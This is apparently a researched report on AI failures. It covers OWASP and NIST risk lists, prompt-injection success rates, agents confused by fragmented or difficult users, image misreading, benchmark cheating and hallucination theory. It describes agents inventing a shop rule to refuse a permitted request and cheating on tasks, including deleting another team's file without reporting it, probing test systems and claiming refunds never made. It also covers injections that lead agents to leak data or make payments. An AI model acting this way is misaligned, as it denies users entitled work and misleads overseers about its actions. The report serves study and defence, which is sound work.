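| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human–agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means that an application can do damage because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. Several entries need no attacker. Misinformation includes ordinary hallucination, cascading failures start from any single fault that spreads between agents, and a rogue agent may have drifted from its purpose. OWASP also defines prompt injection more broadly than NIST does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that the term covers even a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

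Microsoft, NIST and OWASP all include injection, poisoning and the supply chain in their lists, and both OWASP's agent list and Microsoft's later lists cover memory and messages between agents. The three organizations' lists are not independent, so the overlap probably reflects a shared vocabulary as much as shared evidence. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names among its expert reviewers Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy, and Pete Bryan and Dan Jones, who worked on Microsoft's.

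### How often injection succeeds in tests

The largest public figures on these attacks come from competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The models worked as agents in 41 scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so the weakness does not seem specific to one company's training.

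Gray Swan, a security company, has repeatedly run public contests of this kind since late 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants try to make agents take irreversible actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments.

Developers also test their own models, and their results are more recent. SuperAlign, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* report Anthropic's published figures for successive Claude models. Cross reports OpenAI's October 2026 figure for GPT-6 Sol.

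| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer by its screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | SuperAlign |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | SuperAlign |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | SuperAlign |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding with a restricted set of tools | 200 | 0% | SuperAlign |
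| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | not given | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | not given | 2.87% | Cross |

An attacker's chance of success can rise sharply with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of success. At 17.8%, success within 200 attempts would be practically certain. The measured figure for Opus 4.6 was 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and never in others, so an average rate can hide a few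 very weak scenarios.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it does not establish immunity. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for cases the testers missed rather than choosing attacks at random.

Models have clearly become better at resisting injection within a single developer's tests. On Gray Swan's test, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5, and Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more on injection than on any other area of agent safety. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections in OpenAI's tests, so the remaining problem is mostly in the other content a model reads rather than in what its user types.

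Comparing scores from different tests is much less reliable. On coding, Opus 4.6 scored 0% and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%, which more likely reflects a harder test than a weaker model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, scoring too well for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, to find weaknesses that older tests miss.

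Comparing companies is harder still. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of three developers and found that only one had published attack success rates by number of attempts, or with safeguards on and off. It also cites an outside test of jailbreaks on GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% once the attacker could continue over several turns, a rise that readers could not see from a single overall rate.

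### From possible to common

Red teaming is good at proving that a failure can happen, since one successful attack is enough. It can also expose combinations that nobody would think to look for in a model on its own. Microsoft's testers found, for example, that a single injection could plant a false memory that the agent carried into later sessions. They could also often learn how a system worked just by asking it.

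A failed attack shows less about a model's security than a successful one does. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could do, and that the results describe a model only at the time of testing. New attacks can make those results outdated even if the model stays the same.

Neither result shows how often a failure happens in use. That depends on how many people attack a system and how many of their attacks work, but a red team makes all the attacks in its tests. Even for its own tests, Microsoft gives no rate, reporting only that indirect injection and memory poisoning occurred at "high frequency", without the number of attempts or systems. Its testers also defeated human approval steps more consistently than anything else.

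Expert judgement and incident counts can rank risks very differently, as OWASP's 2026 list shows. OWASP (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents and the views of hundreds of experts. The experts ranked prompt injection first for the third edition running. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts, while misinformation was among the most frequent problems.

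OWASP attributes the small number of clear injection cases in a public database to teams' efforts to prevent them. This is plausible, but the number would also be small if attackers seldom tried injection or victims never noticed it. A stolen address does not show which web page requested it, so whoever records the incident may well file it as a data leak. Neither the incident counts nor the test results can distinguish between these explanations.

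An operator can act without settling the question. OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes get through, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest much the same. If the lamp shop's payment tool can only refund the card that bought the lamp, and only up to the price paid, then a planted instruction to send money elsewhere fails however the model responds. Dana's address needs separate protection, because an assistant that can look it up and contact outside websites can still disclose it.

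## Controlled tests of how systems take in a request

Most users aren't trying to trick an AI system, but it can still misunderstand their requests. A user might leave out a detail, add it three messages later, or attach a photograph that the model misreads. In a controlled test, researchers give the model a task with a known answer and vary only how the task is presented. Thousands of conversations with real people would be slow and expensive, so another language model often plays the user, working from a script that contains the facts of the task.

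### One task in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

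Fifteen models attempted each task in three forms: the original instruction, the instruction split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces spread over several messages. The tasks included writing code, querying databases, calling tools and summarising documents. With ten runs of each combination, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores on the list of pieces averaged 95.1% of scores on the original instruction, so splitting the instruction lost little information. When the pieces arrived over several messages, scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment, dropped from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths.

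Laban and Hayashi divide this loss into lost ability and lost consistency. They measure ability, which they call aptitude, by a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of the same task. They measure inconsistency, which they call unreliability, by the gap between the model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

The split depends partly on the measures chosen. Four of the six kinds of task have only right and wrong answers. On these tasks, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score, 100, as one that succeeds every time, and its failures count only as unreliability. In practice, the result still means that a user who gets a wrong answer might well get a right one by starting again.

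The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that answer after the user supplied the missing facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Two models designed to reason at length before answering did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

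A user can avoid the problem by putting everything in one message, but only if they already know everything they want. An interface can help by repeating the user's earlier messages automatically. Laban and Hayashi tried this with two models on four kinds of task:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| Pieces as a list in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
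| Pieces over several messages | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| The same, repeating all earlier pieces in each message | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| The same, repeating all pieces once at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Repeating everything at the end worked better, but in a real product there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last. That left most of the gap for the model's developer to close. Turning the randomness setting down to its lowest value made GPT-4o very consistent with complete instructions, but a gap of about 30 points remained when the pieces came separately.

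The simulated user always supplied every fact by the end and stayed on the subject, so Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse. But they might go better, because real users often give most of the details at once, and a person who read "three hours" might immediately object that the snowballs melt. The simulated user only chose the next piece of information and put it into words.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for newer models on some of the same tasks. On maths problems delivered in pieces, seven models from 2026 scored between 49.6% and 89.9%, while the best score in the 2025 experiment was 70.7%. On tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 52.6%, lower than many of the 2025 models. The two studies used different simulated users and different selections of tasks.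 The newer study also gives no scores for the same problems in a single message, so its results don't show how much of the original drop remains.

### What a system fills in

A system that receives an incomplete request can ask about the missing part or guess. Tests of fallbacks cover when it should ask. Xie and colleagues recorded a conversation in which the system guessed wrong even after asking.

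A simulated user wanted a short program that describes the weather from a temperature and a wind speed. The agent asked in a single message about the units, the cut-off points for words such as "cold", and how long the phrases should be. The user replied that the units were not specified and that a simple phrase would do. The agent then assumed Fahrenheit and miles per hour and made up its own cut-offs. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, its program produced "freezing with a light breeze", but the user's rules called for "cold and gentle". When a more forthcoming simulated user stated the rules, the agent asked about the missing ones and wrote a program that followed them.

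The cut-offs the agent invented were reasonable, and another user might have been happy with them. This user could have answered the whole question, and the agent could have asked again about the part the user skipped. An interface could also have shown the assumptions beside the finished program, where someone who uses Celsius would notice "Fahrenheit" at once.

A model may correctly guess a preference the user hasn't stated, but an updated version may guess differently. For example, a user who has always received a weekly summary as a table without asking for one could start receiving paragraphs after an update. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Laban and Hayashi compared how successive versions of a model fill in the same incomplete request, so their results don't show how often this happens. Writing the preference into the request or the operator's standing instructions would at least make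 it explicit.

### Users who are harder to help

Simulated users are usually cooperative, which can make agents look better than they are. Xie and colleagues therefore searched for ways of talking that make an agent fail while leaving the task possible. A language model read conversations between a simulated user and the agent, looked for a weakness in the agent, and rewrote the description of the user's manner to exploit it. The researchers kept the new description if the agent did worse and checks showed that the user had kept to the assigned goal and facts. After several rounds, they tested the most damaging description, unchanged, on tasks not used in the search.

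They look for the manner *p* that maximises the average of *J*ᵢ(*p*₀) − *J*ᵢ(*p*), where *J*ᵢ is the agent's expected score on task *i* in conversations where the user kept to the task, and *p*₀ is the manner of the test's ordinary user. Nearly all conversations with *p* must also keep the task intact, because a simulated user can easily spoil a test. Xie and colleagues found that the simulated user had made a task-critical error in 28% of an earlier set of 872 conversations with sceptical, confused, impatient or incoherent users.

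GPT-5.4's score fell in all 12 settings tested, with losses ranging from 5.8 percentage points in banking to 33.7 in maths. The researchers then repeated the search for seven agents in four fields, and every score fell, by a median of 22.9 points. The losses varied widely, with GLM-5.2 losing only 0.8 points in maths.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers paired failed GPT-5.4 conversations with successful ones on the same task. They sorted the agent's errors into six modes:

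- *Trusting an unchecked user report.* The agent accepts the user's description of a phone or an account when it could have run a diagnostic tool.
- *Committing to part of a request.* The agent takes a one-time action on the item the user has confirmed without checking whether other items need attention.
- *Inventing a constraint.* The agent refuses a permitted combination of requests because it wrongly infers a rule against it.
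- *Abandoning a conditional request.* The user says to proceed only if something is true, and the agent gives up instead of finding out.
- *Assuming a tool is unavailable.* The agent drops a step, or asks the user about it, although it has the tool it needs.
- *Stopping at the first option.* The agent acts before it has listed the alternatives or settled which record the user means.

In an online shopping task, the agent invented a constraint. A customer wanted to exchange a laptop for another model, have it sent to a different address, and change a watch. She made these requests one by one, but the agent had all the details before it acted, and she approved its summary. It then refused to make both laptop changes, claiming that the shop allowed only one modification per order. That limit applied to changing items, not addresses. The agent completed all three requests for the ordinary simulated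 user, who made them earlier in the conversation.

So the customer's manner seems to have triggered a failure in interpretation and planning after the request was complete. Requests that arrived bit by bit often coincided with the system stopping at the first option or assuming a tool was unavailable. Sparse information often coincided with the system trusting an unchecked report. Xie and colleagues treat these links as associations, and their counts exclude cases where the two language-model judges disagreed.

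The agent could have prevented nearly all of these failures, partly because the researchers left out those caused by information that was truly missing. Two human reviewers checked 150 failures that had passed the automated checks, with a third settling disagreements. They confirmed that 148 had kept the task intact and found an identifiable agent error in 143. An interface could also have prevented some of the errors. The laptop customer's instructions were to reveal all her remaining needs if the agent went through a checklist for the whole order, and a shop could show that checklist on the screen.

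The size of the effect depends heavily on which model plays the user. When other models played the same difficult telecom customers, GPT-5.4 lost fewer than 5 points instead of 25.3. The search also looks for the most damaging manner, so it does not measure how many real customers behave that way. In airline and retail conversations, the difficult users were closer to real people than the ordinary simulated users were, on measures such as how they disclose information, but still did not fully match them. The rules also forbade the difficult users to leave with the problem unsolved, which real customers can do.

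### Misperceived input

A complete, clear request can still fail because the model misreads what comes with it. If Dana sends the lamp shop a photograph of both lamps, the assistant has to identify which one is cracked.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times.

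The five most consistent models scored between 96% and 98% on the usual measure, the share of single answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct. A model with five correct answers has a single-try accuracy of 83% on that question, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer, so its consistency score is 33%. Multiplying the scores of all four questions in a family gives the family's score, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. On this score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

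If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The higher figure of 85.8% means errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail its close variants. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused little trouble.

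The original questions are only relatively easy. People who tried them got 90.8% right, so the best models were more accurate than one person on a single try. Different people tried each original question and nobody tried the variants, so there is no human consistency figure to compare with the models' 85.8%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image, at 31%, and miscounted objects, at 23%. Another 8% came from overlooking details in the question, as when a model gave the standard answer to a famous riddle with a crucial detail changed.

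These proportions describe the test better than they describe everyday use. Images accompany 58% of the questions, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. A language model assigned the causes, and a second one chose the same cause in 84% of cases (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles, also found that misreading the image was the most common error, ahead of faulty reasoning.

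More reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. This may be because a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts.

Flawed questions can also make a system appear to fail. In the pilot of *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, under-specified questions caused many apparent failures to see. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 families in their final audit because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers or similar faults.

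Without those questions, a user could do little except check the answer, and checking a count of mugs takes about as long as counting them. An interface might help more, for example by letting Dana circle the crack. The test gave models no outside tools, so it does not show how well they would do in a product that lets them enlarge part of a picture. It also leaves out the user's next message, where the user might tell the model to look again.

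### Meeting the letter of a task

Sometimes a system reads a request accurately but meets only its letter. This is reward hacking, which researchers also simply call cheating.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios several times, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

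The rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan also reports 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so models from the same developer can differ greatly. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, means little, but the difference between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to dismiss.

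The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating differently, as an action that goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. Under that definition, deleting the other team's file would be cheating only if the instructions had put the file off limits. AISI also treats its rates as lower bounds, because the language model that reviews the traces may miss some cases. Rates from the two organisations are therefore not comparable.

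Users can reduce cheating by spelling out what is forbidden, but this doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises that involved finding a hidden code. When the instructions included no warning against cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of cases, for instance by looking up published solutions. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more than they had without a warning. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

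Looking up the published solution is a failure here because the exercise was meant to measure skill, but nobody had told the models that before the warning. Someone who only wanted the hidden code might have been happy with a published solution.

What an agent learns about how its work will be judged can also affect whether it cheats. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), researchers told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when there was no teammate's work to copy, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so an operator who shares past work between agents may need to remove the cheats rather than just label them.

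In the shared store case, the agent could have checked who was using the file, and the operator could have made files in use impossible to delete. The user could have asked the agent not to delete those files, but only if they had foreseen the problem. Gray Swan's measure counts whether an agent cheated but not how much harm the shortcut did, so deleting a file that takes ten minutes to rebuild counts the same as deleting one that nobody can replace.

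## Controlled tests of hallucination

A system can interpret a request correctly and still hallucinate, stating as fact something that neither the available sources nor real-world facts support. Researchers usually test for this by asking a model questions with known answers, with or without documents to consult. They disagree about what to count, and this alone can change a model's measured hallucination rate by tens of percentage points.

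### What the word covers

Language researchers first used the word "hallucination" mainly for errors in summaries and other output that should follow a source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine would contain an intrinsic hallucination, and one adding that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine would contain an extrinsic one.

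A second distinction is between output that is unfaithful to its source and output that is false about the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is unfaithful to the document but correct. This answer helps a reader who wants to know about Google, but not an editor who wants to know what the document contains. It is not a hallucination by the definition above, because it is true, but the editor could still call it a failure.

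NIST calls its category "confabulation" rather than "hallucination". The word comes from medicine, where it describes how patients with brain damage fill gaps in their memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive anyone.

### One word for several failures

Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, criticizes NIST's "confabulation" and Microsoft's "hallucinations" for each merging six different patterns. These include filling a gap with a plausible invention, presenting a partial analysis as complete, and confirming an answer instead of rechecking it. The patterns also differ in their remedies. More source material may help a model that is filling a gap, but may make things worse for one that is already drawing on the wrong material. Beyer derived the patterns from more than 660 hours of legal work with one Claude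 model, which also helped to name them. They are useful descriptions of one person's experience, but that experience is weak evidence for these six in particular.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a testable way to classify hallucinations. They count only confident errors, so "I'm not sure, but maybe 1998" is not a hallucination even if it is wrong. They then repeat the question with different wording, instructions and randomness settings, but without hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a "confabulation", a narrower use of the word than NIST's.

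The first name comes from a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

The labels depend on how many rewordings the researchers try, since one more can change a label from confabulation to illusion but never the reverse. About ten rewordings gave labels close to those from 30 (a kappa of about 0.8). When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, correction methods worked far better on illusions than on confabulations. Detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors, although readers need less help with the uncertain ones.

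Few researchers distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty. In an audit by Kim and colleagues, only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should make the distinction, but only four had done so in their own work.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object that the usual view is too narrow, because fluent text can pass an accuracy check and still mislead a reader.

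The main reply to the complaint about merging is that these errors share a mechanism. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known version of this argument. It avoids the dispute over definitions by dividing all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and asking why a model would produce any errors.

### Why training leaves errors

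Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, fits the model to a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues generously assume that this text contains no mistakes. They compare writing a valid text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a text is valid.

1. Make a test set in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random.
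2. Use the language model as a judge. It assigns a probability to every text, so let it accept a text when that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
3. Count its mistakes as a judge. An error that it accepts is one to which it gives an appreciable probability, so it will also sometimes write that error.

Working this through gives a lower bound on the share of the model's own output that is wrong:

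err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err_judge is the share of the test set that the model misjudges, and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and for many facts there are far more ways to be wrong than right. So a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will produce errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges.

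Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects names to dates and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing the right date, but it has learned that a date comes after "was born on". When one leading open model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

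The number of facts that appear exactly once in a training text gives a rough idea of how many facts it leaves out, which nobody can count directly. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

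When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. A related model that reasons before it answers spelled the word out and correctly found one D. Models also often invent references, which is harder to explain because most publications are mentioned several times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

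Miscounted letters and wrong birthdays share a mechanism only at a very general level. Spelling out a word corrects the letter count but doesn't help with a birthday the model has never seen, so Kim and colleagues' criticism still holds despite the reply.

The theorem is also limited to models fresh from pretraining, which developers train further before release. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined a fact as anything in the training distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks.

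### Why grading rewards a guess

According to the second half of the account, later training does not remove the problem because most tests of language models reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than declining and sometimes scores higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

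The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold the examiner chooses. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

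With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) Declining scores 0. A guess at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, the 60% guess would have an expected score of 0.6.

The right threshold depends on the stakes. An invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for a lift.

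In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how grading affects whether a simple safeguard improves a model's score. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without the safeguard, which had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so it would lower the model's score on an ordinary leaderboard. But when each wrong answer lost one point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

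### Objections to the account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that changing incentives cannot remove the cause of hallucination. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, always continues the text it receives, and in their view it cannot detect when its output is no longer factual. They report that false answers disappeared when they added an outside program that checked each claim against a structured store of facts and blocked the ones it could not confirm.

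But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and they accept that a model can learn to produce it. The disagreement is over whether it can do so for the questions it would otherwise get wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports an experiment that changed the reward used to train the model Qwen3-8B. Afterwards the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Declining at random would have left that accuracy about the same, so the model must have some usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. The signal is weak, since about 60% of the remaining answers were still wrong. Checking answers against an outside source can do better where somebody has already compiled the facts.

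Other experiments show that stating a penalty for wrong answers often changes little. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under several penalties and never declined. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined 4.91% of the time with no penalty and 20.76% with a penalty of 100. It still answered nearly four in five questions at that penalty, even though answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found almost no change even when the prompt told models to use their own stated confidence to decide whether to answer.

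A model that declines more questions under a stated threshold may be responding to the prompt's wording rather than to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

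The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored better by declining every question. The incentive account concerns what developers reward over many rounds of training and selection, so these results don't refute it, but they do show that a sentence in the prompt is a weak substitute for changing those rewards. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

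### Where an invention enters

The mechanism explains why a model might guess. A false statement can arise in at least four ways between a request and its effects, and all four could happen with the lamp shop's assistant.

- *No source was supplied.* Dana asks when her lamp first went on sale. Nothing the assistant has read contains the date, and it gives one anyway. The error arises in interpretation, when the assistant should have looked the date up or declined, and reaches Dana in the answer.
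- *The source was supplied and misread.* The returns page allows 30 days from delivery, and the assistant takes this as 30 days from purchase. The error lies in interpretation.
- *The citation does not say what is claimed.* The assistant promises free collection and links to the returns page, which is real but never mentions collection. The error arises in the answer, and the link makes it more convincing.
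- *The system reports an action it never took.* The assistant tells Dana it has refunded £40, but it never called the payment tool. The error is again in the answer, and the trace exposes it at once.

If the returns page were out of date and the assistant repeated it accurately, Dana would get a false answer, but the error would come from the page rather than from hallucination.

Users often report the last kind, and tests of agents have also found it by comparing the tasks agents claim to have finished with those that pass a check. Most hallucination benchmarks only require the model to answer, so they cannot detect this kind and mainly cover the other three.

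### Answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult questions across 42 topics, from law to software. The models have no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions graded wrong, partly correct or not attempted.

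*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the current edition of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. It dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Values marked ≈ below are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025 questions) | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Grok 4 (2025 questions) | 39% | ≈39% | 64% | ≈0 |
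| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025 questions) | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025 questions) | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 questions) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score of 2025, and Fable 5.2 has the best now. Models have improved a lot in a year, even though the question set got harder. Yet Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 4.1. It gives far fewer wrong answers but also leaves far fewer questions unanswered, so wrong answers are a larger share of the two combined.

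The lowest rate in the current edition is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes close at 8%, probably because it declines most questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and in 2025 its net score would have placed it fourth out of 36.

Other tests show the same trade-off between declining to answer and hallucinating. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but one hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and the other on 58.7%, because the first declined far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini were too cautious, each declining about half the questions. Developers also shift this balance from one release to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

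### Answers from documents

Many products search a collection of documents and pass what they find to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This often helps with facts the model did not see in training, but it does not eliminate hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools that use this method hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Such errors may occur because the search returns the wrong court case or because the model misreads the right one.

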